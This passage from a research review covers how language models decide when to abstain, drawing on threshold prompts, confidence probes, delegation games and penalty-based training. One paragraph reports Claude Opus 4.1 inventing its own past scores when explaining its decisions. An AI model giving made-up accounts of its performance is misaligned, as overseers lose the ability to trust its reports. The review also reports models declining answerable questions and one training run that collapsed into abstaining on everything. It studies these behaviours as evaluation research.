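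A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. With the "I abstain" line, Moon's small models abstained on more than 90% of questions and chose fairly well which ones to answer, but hardly responded to the threshold. An evaluator might have called them cautious after reporting only the abstention rate, or concluded that they followed the rule after reporting only their accuracy on answered questions.

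Moon also asks evaluators to explain how they count abstentions and to check important results with a second method. The counting method can greatly change the result. For one reasoning model based on OLMo 3, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a search for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%.

The second quantity is easy to measure, because the evaluator only has to repeat the questions at several thresholds. To measure the third, the evaluator needs an answer to every question, including those the model declined, and a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the decision to abstain.

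## Checking abstention against independent measures of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues built their experiment around an independent measure of confidence. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B the same 1,000 questions several times, first with no option to abstain and then with different instructions about when to do so. A cautious prompt is the same for every question, so it can't be the reason a model abstains on one and answers the next. If confidence measured in the first phase predicts those choices, the model is probably using some information about the question.

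### Confidence measured before abstention is possible

The questions came from SimpleQA, with three wrong options added to each. The researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option, then used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities so that they roughly matched the model's success rate. They also showed the model its answer in a separate query and asked it to state its confidence. Asking separately avoids a weakness of the coding contracts, where each model wrote its percentage and its decision together.

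In the second phase, the researchers offered "5" as a way to abstain and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but stated no reward or penalty. For GPT-4o, each 10-point rise in first-phase confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia, or any of ten measures of topic and phrasing. It also predicted abstention in the other three models, and adding verbal confidence improved the predictions in all four.

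But the models were not very good at choosing what to decline:

| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained | Correct among answers given | Correct among answers withheld (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% |

(The last column assumes that each model would have got as many questions right in total as it did when it had to answer.)

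About 60% of the answers GPT-4o withheld would have been right. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, abstaining would have lowered its score from 27 to 17 points per 100 questions. J, the measure Zong and colleagues used, is between 0.06 and 0.14 for the four models. GPT-5 mini reached 0.44 with the I-CALM prompt, though on different questions.

Part of the reason is that the models' confidence was only moderately informative. The option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75, and verbal confidence only 0.53 to 0.60, yet the decisions partly followed verbal confidence too. The tone of the prompt also mattered, probably by making the models abstain more overall, while their confidence influenced which questions they declined. A model can therefore comply with the prompt and use self-knowledge at the same time. Models vary a lot in how strongly they react to the same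 wording. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

### Changing a model's confidence directly

These correlations don't prove that low confidence causes abstention, since some other feature of a question could produce both. To test causation, the researchers altered the activations of only one model, Gemma 3 27B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

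The researchers picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase. Gemma had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining on 25 of them, and only slightly on the other 25. The researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the slight-preference average from the strong-preference one. Adding the difference to Gemma's activations on a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

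Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions when its internal state was not altered. At the strongest settings, lowering its confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and raising its confidence cut abstention to 7%. The prompt and the questions stayed the same, so the change in internal state must have caused the difference.

It is less certain that this internal state was confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the 50 questions by how much Gemma preferred its answer to abstaining, so the difference between the groups could partly reflect a general willingness to answer. A further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence. But the measure of confidence in that analysis includes the probability of choosing "5", which is very close to the outcome that confidence is supposed to explain. Activations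 from the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain, would give a cleaner test. The researchers used the second phase because it is standard practice to take activations from the same setting in which one will alter them.

The intervention had a much larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on how often its answers were right. Its answers were right 59% of the time at the most cautious setting and 54% at the boldest. The extra answers at the boldest setting were therefore right about 51% of the time, so even at its most cautious, Gemma was only slightly better than random at choosing which questions to answer.

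### Thresholds given by instruction

In the last phase, the researchers prompted each model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct. They told it to answer if this estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The thresholds ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the small models in Moon's main experiment. Moon did not ask the models for a private estimate first, which may explain some of the difference. For GPT-4o, the threshold and first-phase confidence affected abstention about equally.

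GPT-4o was still far more cautious than the instructions required. A model that followed them exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. According to the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this happens at a threshold of 46%. At 60% confidence, it happens at about 10%, so GPT-4o declined around half of the questions on which its confidence was six times the required level.

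At 80% confidence, the other models' even points were thresholds of 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek came closest to the correct 80%, but its decisions were the least consistent. Raising the threshold 10 points above the even point increased its chance of abstaining from 50% to only 56%, compared with 65% for Gemma.

These figures depend on the researchers' measure of confidence. The models' outputs did not include their own confidence estimates, so GPT-4o may have followed the threshold more closely than it appears to, but with lower estimates than the researchers'. Gemma's result also depends on the choice of prompt. Of the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried, 13 produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%, where a model should abstain on almost everything.

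### Opt-out tests on animals

Testing confidence through the choice to abstain comes from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are. In the usual design, as Watson (2024) describes it in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, an animal can opt out of a task for a fixed payoff, or try it and receive a larger reward if it succeeds. This is the same offer as a benchmark question with credit for abstaining, except that the animal actually receives the payoff.

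In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw a series of images and were then tested on which of two had appeared first. They did worse when the two images had been close together in the series, and they declined more of those tests. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

An animal could produce results like these without monitoring its own memory or judgement. Suppose it has to classify lines as long or short and keeps failing on those of medium length. It could learn to opt out whenever it sees a medium line, as it might learn to avoid a plant that makes it ill. *The comparative study of metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues) used formal models to show that this explanation is hard to exclude when experiments directly reward the opt-out response, as many have done.

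*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews several ways to address the problem. Some researchers give the animal new tasks and images to see whether it still opts out at the right times. Others withhold rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that the animal can't link an outcome to a particular image. A third group makes the animal choose whether to opt out before the test appears, to address the possibility that it opts out only because no answer attracts it strongly enough to compete with the opt-out button. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple learning can't fully explain the results for great apes and some macaques.

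Some philosophers and psychologists still doubt that these animals monitor themselves. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that an animal could opt out because it judges the option risky, without representing its own uncertainty. Such an animal would still have an estimate of its chances, which is all an evaluator of language models needs. The worry about learned cues matters more for language models, because they are trained on a great deal of text about which subjects and exam questions people find hard.

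### Answering or handing over to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; ICLR 2026) adapted the opt-out test for language models in a way meant to make such cues less useful. It tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on graduate-level science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, using multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both sets.

The Delegate Game begins with a baseline test in which the model answers every question. The game prompt then lists 50 questions with the model's baseline answers, without indicating which are correct, and shows whether a simulated teammate got each question right. The model is then given a new question, which it can answer itself or hand to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible.

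A model should answer when its probability of being correct is higher than the teammate's success rate. This threshold resembles a credit for abstaining, but the model has to infer it from the teammate's record. The prompt includes no praise for caution or penalty for errors.

Ackerman then measured whether models handed over the questions they had got wrong in the baseline test. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, including the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, the share of symbols and digits, and (for GPQA) human ratings of difficulty. Where a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for that model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The resulting partial correlation is 0 if the decisions are unrelated to the baseline results after these controls, and 1 if they match perfectly.

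Many models had partial correlations reliably above zero, and newer models generally did better, but the highest was only about 0.3. This is partly because a model can be unsure and still get a question right. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the model's baseline uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread its probability over the multiple-choice options, the highest correlation rose to nearly 0.5.

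Even the models that did well often relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on those. Almost 30% of the visible features that reliably predicted delegation were misleading in this way. The estimate of what educated people would know, combined with the other visible features, often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own results did.

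The choices also rarely improved the team's score. Delegating at random can't, on average, raise that score above both the model's own success rate and its teammate's. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat both, by 5 percentage points on GPQA and 9 on SimpleQA. Some models delegated too little even when their teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering, which Ackerman suspects comes from their training.

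When the prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its own score on the first 50 questions. It claimed 22% before handing over one question and 64% before answering another. Its stated reasons probably had little to do with why it made its choices, which is a good reason to test decisions instead of explanations.

Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, the Pass Game, with an ordinary stated payoff of one point for a correct answer, minus one for an error and zero for passing. The results were broadly similar, but decisions followed the estimate of what educated people would know more closely than in the Delegate Game. They also seemed to follow the model's own uncertainty less closely, though that difference could be due to chance. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their replies also tended to follow visible signs of difficulty more closely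 than delegation decisions did. A payoff prompt may therefore make a model rely more on how hard a question looks and less on its own uncertainty.

Models might also delegate because of what primate researchers call response competition. In the main game, a model chooses between the answer options and the letter for delegating in a single step, so it might delegate only because no option stands out. Ackerman therefore had some models first decide whether to answer or delegate, and showed them the question again only if they chose to answer. The link between uncertainty and delegation weakened but generally remained.

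### Avoiding one's own earlier answer

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. Ackerman shows it a question from the baseline test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without revealing the first. Sometimes the earlier answer was actually correct, so a model can't succeed just by finding the correct answer and has to predict its earlier answer in order to avoid it.

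Models sometimes change an answer simply because the prompt is different. To measure this, Ackerman ran a control in which the message said that the earlier response "was lost in transmission". The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (100% − change rate in the control).

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, it scores 30/80, or 0.375. A model that always avoids its earlier answer scores 1.

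Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman checked whether the models could have scored above zero by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that fitted none of these explanations on both multiple-choice sets. According to an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer to a factual question, it switched to its second choice from the baseline test 71% of the time, compared with the third expected from random switching.

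Knowing that a question is hard doesn't help a model in this game, because it doesn't reveal which option the model picked. But performance in the game is weak evidence of how well a model abstains. GPT-4.1 did well in it, although it had a strong tendency to answer too often in the Delegate Game, and Ackerman concludes that the two abilities are separate.

### Self-knowledge or a general sense of difficulty

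Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so a model that declines whatever looks hard will decline many questions it would have got wrong, even if it has no information about its own abilities. Most payoff experiments can't tell whether a model is using such information or only judging how hard the question looks. For example, 80% of the guesses that GPT-5 mini withheld were wrong, which could have been because it detected gaps in its own knowledge or because it treated questions about obscure people as difficult.

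Both experiments above try to separate the two by controlling for difficulty, but they use different measures. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in random positions, and used its success rate as the measure of difficulty. This rate measures GPT-4o's own reliability, so it is more useful for the other three models, where it shows how another model did on the same question.

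GPT-4o's success rate was a poor predictor of which questions the other models declined. On a scale where 0 means no better than using the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, it scored 0.03 for Gemma, 0.02 for DeepSeek and 0.01 for Qwen. Adding each model's own first-phase confidence raised these scores to 0.08, 0.14 and 0.09. This favours self-knowledge as an explanation, although GPT-4o's confidence would have been a fairer comparison than its success rate, because a question can look harder than it is.

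The researchers also checked Gemma's activations just before the options appeared. These contained almost no information about its later confidence, whereas its activations after it read the options contained a good deal. Gemma's confidence therefore came mostly from considering the possible answers rather than from a first impression of the question.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for a stricter standard, under which a model with real access to its own state should judge itself better than another model can from the same text. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an early report on the Delegate Game, includes a similar test. In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also saw which of its first 50 answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the same record and guessed which new questions Sonnet would get right. These guesses helped predict Sonnet's choices, although Gemini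 had no access to Sonnet's internal state. Sonnet's baseline results still improved the prediction after the analysis accounted for Gemini's guesses. A similar analysis of Grok 3, with controls for visible features, found no reliable effect of Grok's baseline results.

Experiments on predicting correctness have found less evidence of self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were right better than Llama did. A stronger model might do this by working out the correct answer, so the researchers repeated the experiment without showing the answers. They still concluded that the models had little special knowledge of whether their own answers were right.

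*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found the same when models predicted their own behaviour. Asking what capable AI agents in general would do predicted a model's behaviour about as well (a score of 0.28) as asking the model about itself (0.24). The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor than either, scoring 0.35. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own decisions helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger.

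None of the last three experiments measured decisions to abstain, and the Delegate Game results suggest that a model's decisions can draw on information missing from its statements about itself. Even so, *Generalized Correctness Models* and *Strangers to Themselves* weaken the case for self-knowledge, because they suggest that a model can appear to know itself by knowing what models are generally like. Ackerman acknowledges that the games can't exclude every visible cue, or the possibility that developers have trained some models to know which types of question they are bad at.

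A model's judgement of difficulty also does not reliably predict its own errors. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard exam questions were for students only weakly predicted which questions the models themselves would get wrong. A model that used such estimates to decide which tasks to decline would turn down many it could do and attempt many that it would fail.

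The best tasks for separating the two explanations would be ones that some models can do and others can't, like those left out of the coding contracts. An evaluator could offer two models of similar overall ability the same payoff on these tasks, then check whether each model's abstentions match its own errors better than they match the other model's.

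## Models trained with the penalty as a real reward

In the experiments so far, the payoff was only text in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues made it a real reward in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. During training, the model receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. The break-even probability is λ/(1 + λ), so a model trained with λ = 1 should learn to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and one trained with λ = 10 when it is more than 91% likely. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong training.

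A model trained this way can be cautious regardless of the payoff stated in the prompt, because training has already made it cautious. A good score at the penalty used in training therefore doesn't show that the model would respond to a different penalty.

### Caution that rises with the training penalty

The first tests used puzzles about an island where everyone either always lies or always tells the truth. Mohamadi and colleagues trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, each with a different penalty. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, but gave no numbers. The copy trained without a penalty answered nearly everything and got 84% right. The copies trained with a penalty of 1 or 2 abstained on 15% to 30% of the puzzles and got at least 95% of the rest right.

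They then trained five copies of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. The last two columns below apply a penalty of 1 or 10 to the same results, in points per 100 problems:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 81 | 25 |
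| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 80 | 25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 77 | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 60 | 35 |

The copy trained with a penalty of 10 has the best score at a test penalty of 10 and the worst at 1. Its score depends heavily on whether the test suits the level of caution it learned.

In an experiment on medical questions, training with a penalty changed how often a model abstained much more than stating the penalty in the prompt did. Before any penalty training, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 6.6% of the questions when told it would lose 1 point for an error, and on 5.9% when told it would lose 5. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a separate copy with each penalty. The copy trained with the 1-point penalty abstained on about 46% of the questions, and the copy trained with the 5-point penalty abstained on about 93%.

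The abstentions were also well targeted. The copy trained without a penalty was right 88% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time on the mathematics problems that the λ = 1 copy usually declined. On the problems that the λ = 10 copy usually declined, it was right 75% of the time. Declining those problems was still the right decision, because with a 10-point penalty for errors, answering with a 75% chance of being correct loses 1.75 points on average.

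This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it might seem. Both copies started from the same model, so they should find many of the same problems hard. The hard island puzzles also look different because they contain long chains of "if" and "if and only if", and a model could learn to decline whenever it sees such chains. Some abstentions may also have been due to limited space. The puzzle prompt included an instruction to abstain if the model couldn't finish within about 4,000 tokens, and the model cited time or effort in 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers read.

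### One model told several penalties

Training a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on the mathematics problems with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Each prompt stated the penalty, and the reward matched it. This model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points for the five separate models.

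A model can do fairly well in this kind of training while ignoring the stated number. If its behaviour is the same at every penalty, its average reward is

(share correct) − 3.6 × (share wrong),

because 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. It is then in effect training with a fixed penalty of 3.6. The researchers trained a model with exactly that penalty, and it did slightly better than the one that was told the varying penalties. Reading the number could have earned more reward, but the training mostly didn't find that solution.

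### Learned abstention and a separate check

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with leaving it unchanged and checking its answers. They used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. At a threshold of τ, a correct answer earned 1 − τ, an error −τ and an abstention 0, both in training and in the final test.

For the first approach, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on 504 questions from TriviaQA, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. They ran each of four training variants with three different random seeds. For the second approach, the original model answered every question, and the system showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct was above the threshold. One version, the confidence filter, took this estimate from the model's P(True), rescaled on questions with known answers. The other, the learned selector, used a copy of the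 model trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict which answers were right.

The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were absent from the reinforcement learning. Scores are averages over both, in points per 100 questions, and a perfect model would get 25:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
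| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | 57% | 74% | −27.9 |
| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | +0.9 | 10% | 49% | −2.3 |
| Confidence filter | 20% | 23% | +2.4 | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | +4.2 | 10% | 43% | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the original model's losses, but even the best variant scored barely higher than always abstaining would. The differences between variants were inconclusive because separate runs of the same comparison sometimes gave opposite results. The selector reliably beat the filter on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.85, the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector let through about 21%, of which 11% were wrong.

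One variant received prompts that stated different thresholds, but its reward always used 0.75. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, its coverage fell by 2.2 percentage points. In the matching variant, whose reward followed the stated threshold, coverage fell by 2.0 points. As with the mathematics model, tying the reward to the stated threshold did little to make the model use that threshold.

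On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that the researchers had not used for training or rescaling, none of the methods did better than always abstaining. Part of the reason is that the grader accepted only exact matches to a list of answers. A partial human review found correct answers that the grader had rejected. Counting these raised the selector's score to −0.4, which is too close to zero to tell apart from always abstaining.

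Mohamadi and colleagues got a more favourable result for learned abstention. They trained another model to state its confidence with each mathematics answer, then applied the break-even rule to that confidence from outside the model. With a penalty of 1, this method scored almost as well as the model trained to abstain. With a penalty of 10, it scored about 17 points per 100 problems, while the model trained to abstain scored 35. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the mathematics models could reason at length before deciding, whereas Qwen3-14B had to give a short answer with extended reasoning turned off and had far fewer training questions. Which approach works better probably depends on the task and the amount of training.

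### Collapse into constant abstention

Training can also fail because of how the algorithm compares responses. In the main variants that Terven and colleagues tried, the model answered each question eight times, and the algorithm judged each response by

its reward − the average reward of the other seven.

Suppose all eight responses are answers and two are correct. At a threshold of 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. Every reward falls by the same 0.3, so a correct answer still scores about 0.86 above the average of the other seven responses. Raising the threshold changes what the model learns about abstaining only if at least one of the eight responses is an abstention.

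The opposite case, where all eight responses are abstentions, is worse. Every reward is zero, and so is every difference between rewards, so the reward does not train the model to start answering again, even on questions it could get right.

Moon cites a paper on this problem by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Abstention as an action can kill both the reward gradient and the KL anchor*, for the finding that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can collapse into always abstaining. (The reward gradient is the signal that tells the algorithm how to change the weights, and a KL anchor is a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.)

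On the island puzzles, for example, the copy trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything and earning nothing. It could have done much better, since the answers of the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20. About a quarter of the way through its training, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 was also abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles, but this fell to about 10% by the end.

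Near-constant abstention can be a reasonable response to the penalty rather than a failure of training. The medical model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 99.6% of the questions. The copy trained with a penalty of 5 was right on 87% of the few questions it answered, but breaking even at a penalty of 10 takes 91%, so answering as that copy did would have lost points. To check whether near-constant abstention is a training failure, an evaluator can test whether a less cautious version of the model would score above zero at the same penalty.

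### Training on examples of when to abstain

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of the right decision instead of rewarding it. The examples came from about 2,300 TriviaQA questions. For each question, Moon estimated the model's chance of being correct from its rescaled P(True). If the estimate was above the threshold in the prompt, the example reply was the model's own answer. Otherwise, it was "I don't know". Some prompts had a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, some had no rule, and others included an instruction never to abstain.

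The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5, 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered only 17%, though it should have answered more than at 0.5. Only 3% of the training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so the model may have learned to abstain almost always at that threshold, which would have given it little basis for generalizing to others.

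Its caution also depended on the wording of the prompt. All of these prompts set or imply a threshold of 0.75:

| Wording | Answered before training | Answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| The wording used in training | 38% | 1% |
| The same, after "Keep your reply to a few words." | 97% | 94% |
| The same, followed by the "I abstain" line | 3% | 6% |
| An error loses 3 points, "I don't know" earns 0 | 42% | 36% |
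| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 93% | 37% |

Asking for a short reply, which doesn't affect the payoff, removed almost all of the learned caution. When the rule was written as a penalty, the trained model behaved much like the original. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 4 did not make the trained model answer less often.

Training on more varied examples solved only part of the problem. Moon trained another version with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 50% more examples. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and almost never answered a question that it had declined at a lower threshold. At the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. But it failed a stricter test, which Moon had set in advance, of whether its decisions at an unseen threshold matched the training rule for that threshold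 better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Asking for a short reply still made it answer 93% of the questions at 0.75.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge

Moon also tested whether the first trained version had learned to use knowledge of itself. If it had, it should be better at choosing which questions to answer than a method based only on which questions are hard in general. Moon compared the trained version with three alternatives, each answering the same number of questions.

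The copy of OLMo 3 trained on examples based on its own confidence did better than a rule based on visible features, such as how obscure the subject was, but no better than a rule based on how often other models got each question right. It also did no better than a copy trained on examples based on the confidence of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. If the training had taught OLMo to consult its own knowledge, examples based on its own confidence should have given it an advantage. Moon therefore calls what it learned a difficulty prior, meaning a general sense of which questions models tend to get wrong.

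The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, with 3 points off for an error, its score rose from −0.05 to +0.09 per question. Training on examples based on its own confidence also led to better choices than training on examples based on OLMo's, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. This was a single training run tested on 500 questions. Qwen's examples were also more balanced, and 29% of those at a threshold of 0.9 had answers, so the difference between the models may be partly due to the data.

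### Testing a model that has trained on the rule

Once developers train a model on a scoring rule, a test with the same rule in its prompt can no longer show whether the model weighs payoffs in general. Moon trained with the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. If benchmarks adopt one standard wording, other developers may well train on it too. A model could then score well on all of those benchmarks and still guess freely when a user describes in other words how bad an error would be.

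Evaluators therefore need to test payoffs that the model has not seen, including some lower than those in training, since too much caution at a low threshold is as much a mistake as too little at a high one. They also need new phrasings of the same payoff. The second version of OLMo 3 answered less often as the threshold rose, even at values it had not seen, so testing new thresholds alone would not have shown how easily a request for a short reply undid its caution. It would be sensible to include ordinary requests about length or style, which users often make and which shouldn't affect whether an answer is worth the risk.
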